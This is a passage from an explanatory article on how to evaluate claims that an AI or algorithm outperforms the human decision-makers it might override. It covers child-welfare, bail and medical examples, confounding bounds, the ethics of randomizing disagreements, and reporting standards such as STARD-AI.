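Hospital admissions with an injury were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and a plain count of visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.10). All six moved in the right direction, so the tool probably helped, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

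The teams did not investigate more families, or more high-scoring children, when they had the scores. A researcher who measured only agreement with the algorithm would have concluded that the teams ignored it. But the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, which suggests that the teams became better at telling who was safe.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes support this, since the teams mentioned changes in the family's situation more often. A high score was also not always a reason to investigate, because 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

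### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself, so the trial had no group in which it did. Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the control group:

1. Rank the children by score and assume that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did.
2. Where the algorithm and the team agree, use what actually happened to the child.
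3. Where only the team would investigate, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. Where only the algorithm would investigate, subtract an assumed benefit from the harm the child suffered, but never go below zero hospital visits.
5. Repeat with different assumed benefits.

The third step favors the algorithm, because it treats every investigation that only the team wanted as useless. Even so, when investigations are assumed to have realistic benefits, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than the teams that could see its scores, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and the algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation", but this estimate can't establish that. The estimate does show that automation would have brought little benefit here, unless investigations help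 the children with high scores much more than seems likely.

They also tested the smaller change of requiring an investigation for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the scores, but only about 0.1 above when they could. The rule looks nearly pointless for teams that have the tool, but an evaluator who mistakenly compared it with unaided teams would have found it valuable and recommended it.

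### When nobody can randomize

Sometimes the evaluator has only old records, in which people decided for reasons that nobody wrote down. If those reasons also predict the outcome, the comparison has hidden confounding, and the evaluator can justify only a range of estimates for the difference between the AI's and the humans' performance.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show how to avoid making that range wider than it has to be. In the bail example, the judge and the algorithm would both detain the same 100 people, whose behavior on release is unknown. Calculating a range for each party separately and then subtracting allows those people to be dangerous when scoring the judge and harmless when scoring the algorithm, which is impossible. Calculating the difference directly removes them:

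| Method | Algorithm's accuracy minus the judge's |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges, then subtract | −24 to +16 points |
| Range for the difference | −14 to +6 points |

The second range is half as wide and needs no extra assumptions. It still can't show who is better.

Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about the 100 people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would release. If their misconduct rate is between 12%, the rate among people both would release, and 36%, the algorithm's lead is between −1.2 and +3.6 points. The algorithm and the judge are level at 30%, so the algorithm is better unless these 100 people are at least two and a half times as risky as those both would release. Someone who knows the court can assess whether a difference that large is plausible.

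Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, call this kind of tipping point a "breakdown" level. They used one to study credit scores at a large Australian bank. The scores seemed more accurate for high-income applicants, and the breakdown level is the amount of hidden confounding it would take to erase that difference. Besides the random assignment of cases to decision-makers, they describe another source of evidence for the assumption, a substitute outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether a refused applicant defaulted on another loan.

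Guerdan and colleagues tried their method on about 48,000 records of patients whom physicians had considered for a special care program after seeing an algorithm's risk score. They asked whether the score alone would do better than the physicians. They assumed a limit on how far unrecorded information could have changed the odds of enrollment, then calculated a range for the difference in performance. That range showed that the algorithm alone would be worse at identifying patients who didn't need the program, in every group except White patients under 65. With separate ranges for the algorithm and the physicians, the result was clear only for patients aged 65 and over. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, so the test demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about the program.

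It takes more assumptions to call a particular decision a mistake. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that any pattern of bail decisions can look rational if the judge's goals may depend on every detail of the defendant, or if detained people might have behaved in any way. Researchers have to restrict both. They might assume that a defendant's race could affect a judge's goals but that prior missed court dates matter only as a sign of risk. If the judge releases people who are riskier than the detained people could have been under these assumptions, the judge has made a mistake.

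By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes, a more cautious figure than the 32% that Courthouse News reported. In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan simulated two ways of using an algorithm. Replacing judges only on the decisions where they made these mistakes improved results by up to 20%, even under the worst assumptions about missing outcomes. Replacing judges on all decisions made results up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing missed court dates against detention. A study that tested only full replacement could therefore have led the city to reject an algorithm that was worth using for some cases.

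### Whether it is ethical to toss a coin

The usual justification for letting chance decide whether a patient has surgery is equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which option is better. That uncertainty often exists when a competent doctor and an AI with a good record disagree, and the patient gets a decision that one of them would have made anyway.

Randomizing only disagreements also puts fewer people at risk. In the first clinic's trial, 97 patients would get the AI's decision against their doctor's judgment, compared with about 320 if the clinic randomized everyone.

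Equipoise can fail in individual cases. A doctor who is sure that the AI has missed a heart attack shouldn't have to send the patient home. The trial can let doctors veto the AI, as long as the researchers record each veto and keep the patient in the randomly assigned group. Removing vetoed cases would take out the AI's worst mistakes and make it look safer than it is.

Consent is another difficulty. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, a paper on trials of medical tests, warns that patients and staff may be reluctant to take part once they know two tests disagree. Asking for consent before anyone has made a diagnosis would help, though many of the people asked will never be randomized.

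The evaluator can also randomize only the safer kind of disagreement. A clinic could recall some women whom only the AI flagged without ever canceling a recall that a radiologist wanted. Similarly, the coin toss in Cowgill's hiring experiment could give applicants an interview but never take one away. The results of such a trial apply only to the kind of disagreement it randomized because, as Hot and colleagues note, it may be wise to follow a new test when it clears a patient but not when it raises an alarm.

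### What reporting standards require

The main standard for studies of diagnostic AI is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in Nature Medicine after consulting more than 240 people. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers many of the problems described so far. Researchers have to report:

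- whether they chose the AI's threshold in advance
- whether the people who established the truth could see the AI's results
- how they handled unclear results and missing data
- whether the cases resemble those the AI will face in practice
- how the AI's results compare with the truth, in a table
- whether the AI's outputs are stored so that others can audit them

But the checklist is for studies of a test's accuracy, not of overrides. It has no item for a table comparing the AI's decisions with the human's on the same cases, or for whether the human had already seen the AI's answer. A study could follow every item and still not give readers enough information to count the disagreements.

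A completed checklist also doesn't guarantee a complete report. One copy, posted on the preprint site Research Square, is blank in the spaces for sample size, registration, funding and stored outputs. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such standards, describes STARD-AI as long and lacking detailed instructions.

Randomized trials have their own standards, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, these call for the algorithm's version, a description of how people and the AI interact, and an analysis of errors. Because they cover interaction, they are more useful for judging an override, but only for the few systems tested in a trial.

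### Checking a claim

A reader who comes across a claim that an AI outperforms the people it would override can ask:

1. Do the AI's figure and the human's cover the same cases?
2. How many cases did the AI decline or the researchers leave out, and who handled them?
3. Had the human already seen the AI's answer?
4. Who decided which party was right, did they know whose decision was whose, and did they check any agreements?
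5. Are outcomes missing whenever the human decided a certain way?
6. Did anyone pick the threshold, the subgroup or the people after seeing their results, without testing again on new cases or shrinking the estimate?
7. What are the four counts, for people with and without the condition?
8. Is the alternative something that the hospital, court or company would really do?

For the first clinic, a properly worded result might read:

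> The AI abstained on 60 of 1,060 consecutive patients, and doctors treated those 60 as usual. On the other 1,000, the AI was right in an estimated 92% of cases and doctors who had not seen its answer were right in 90%, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 4). The AI and the doctors disagreed about 100 patients, and the AI was right about 60 of them. Blinded adjudicators checked all 100 disagreements and a random sample of 180 of the 900 agreements. We fixed the AI's threshold in advance. We did not test whether the AI does better than doctors who have seen its advice, or whether patients' health would improve if the AI overrode doctors.
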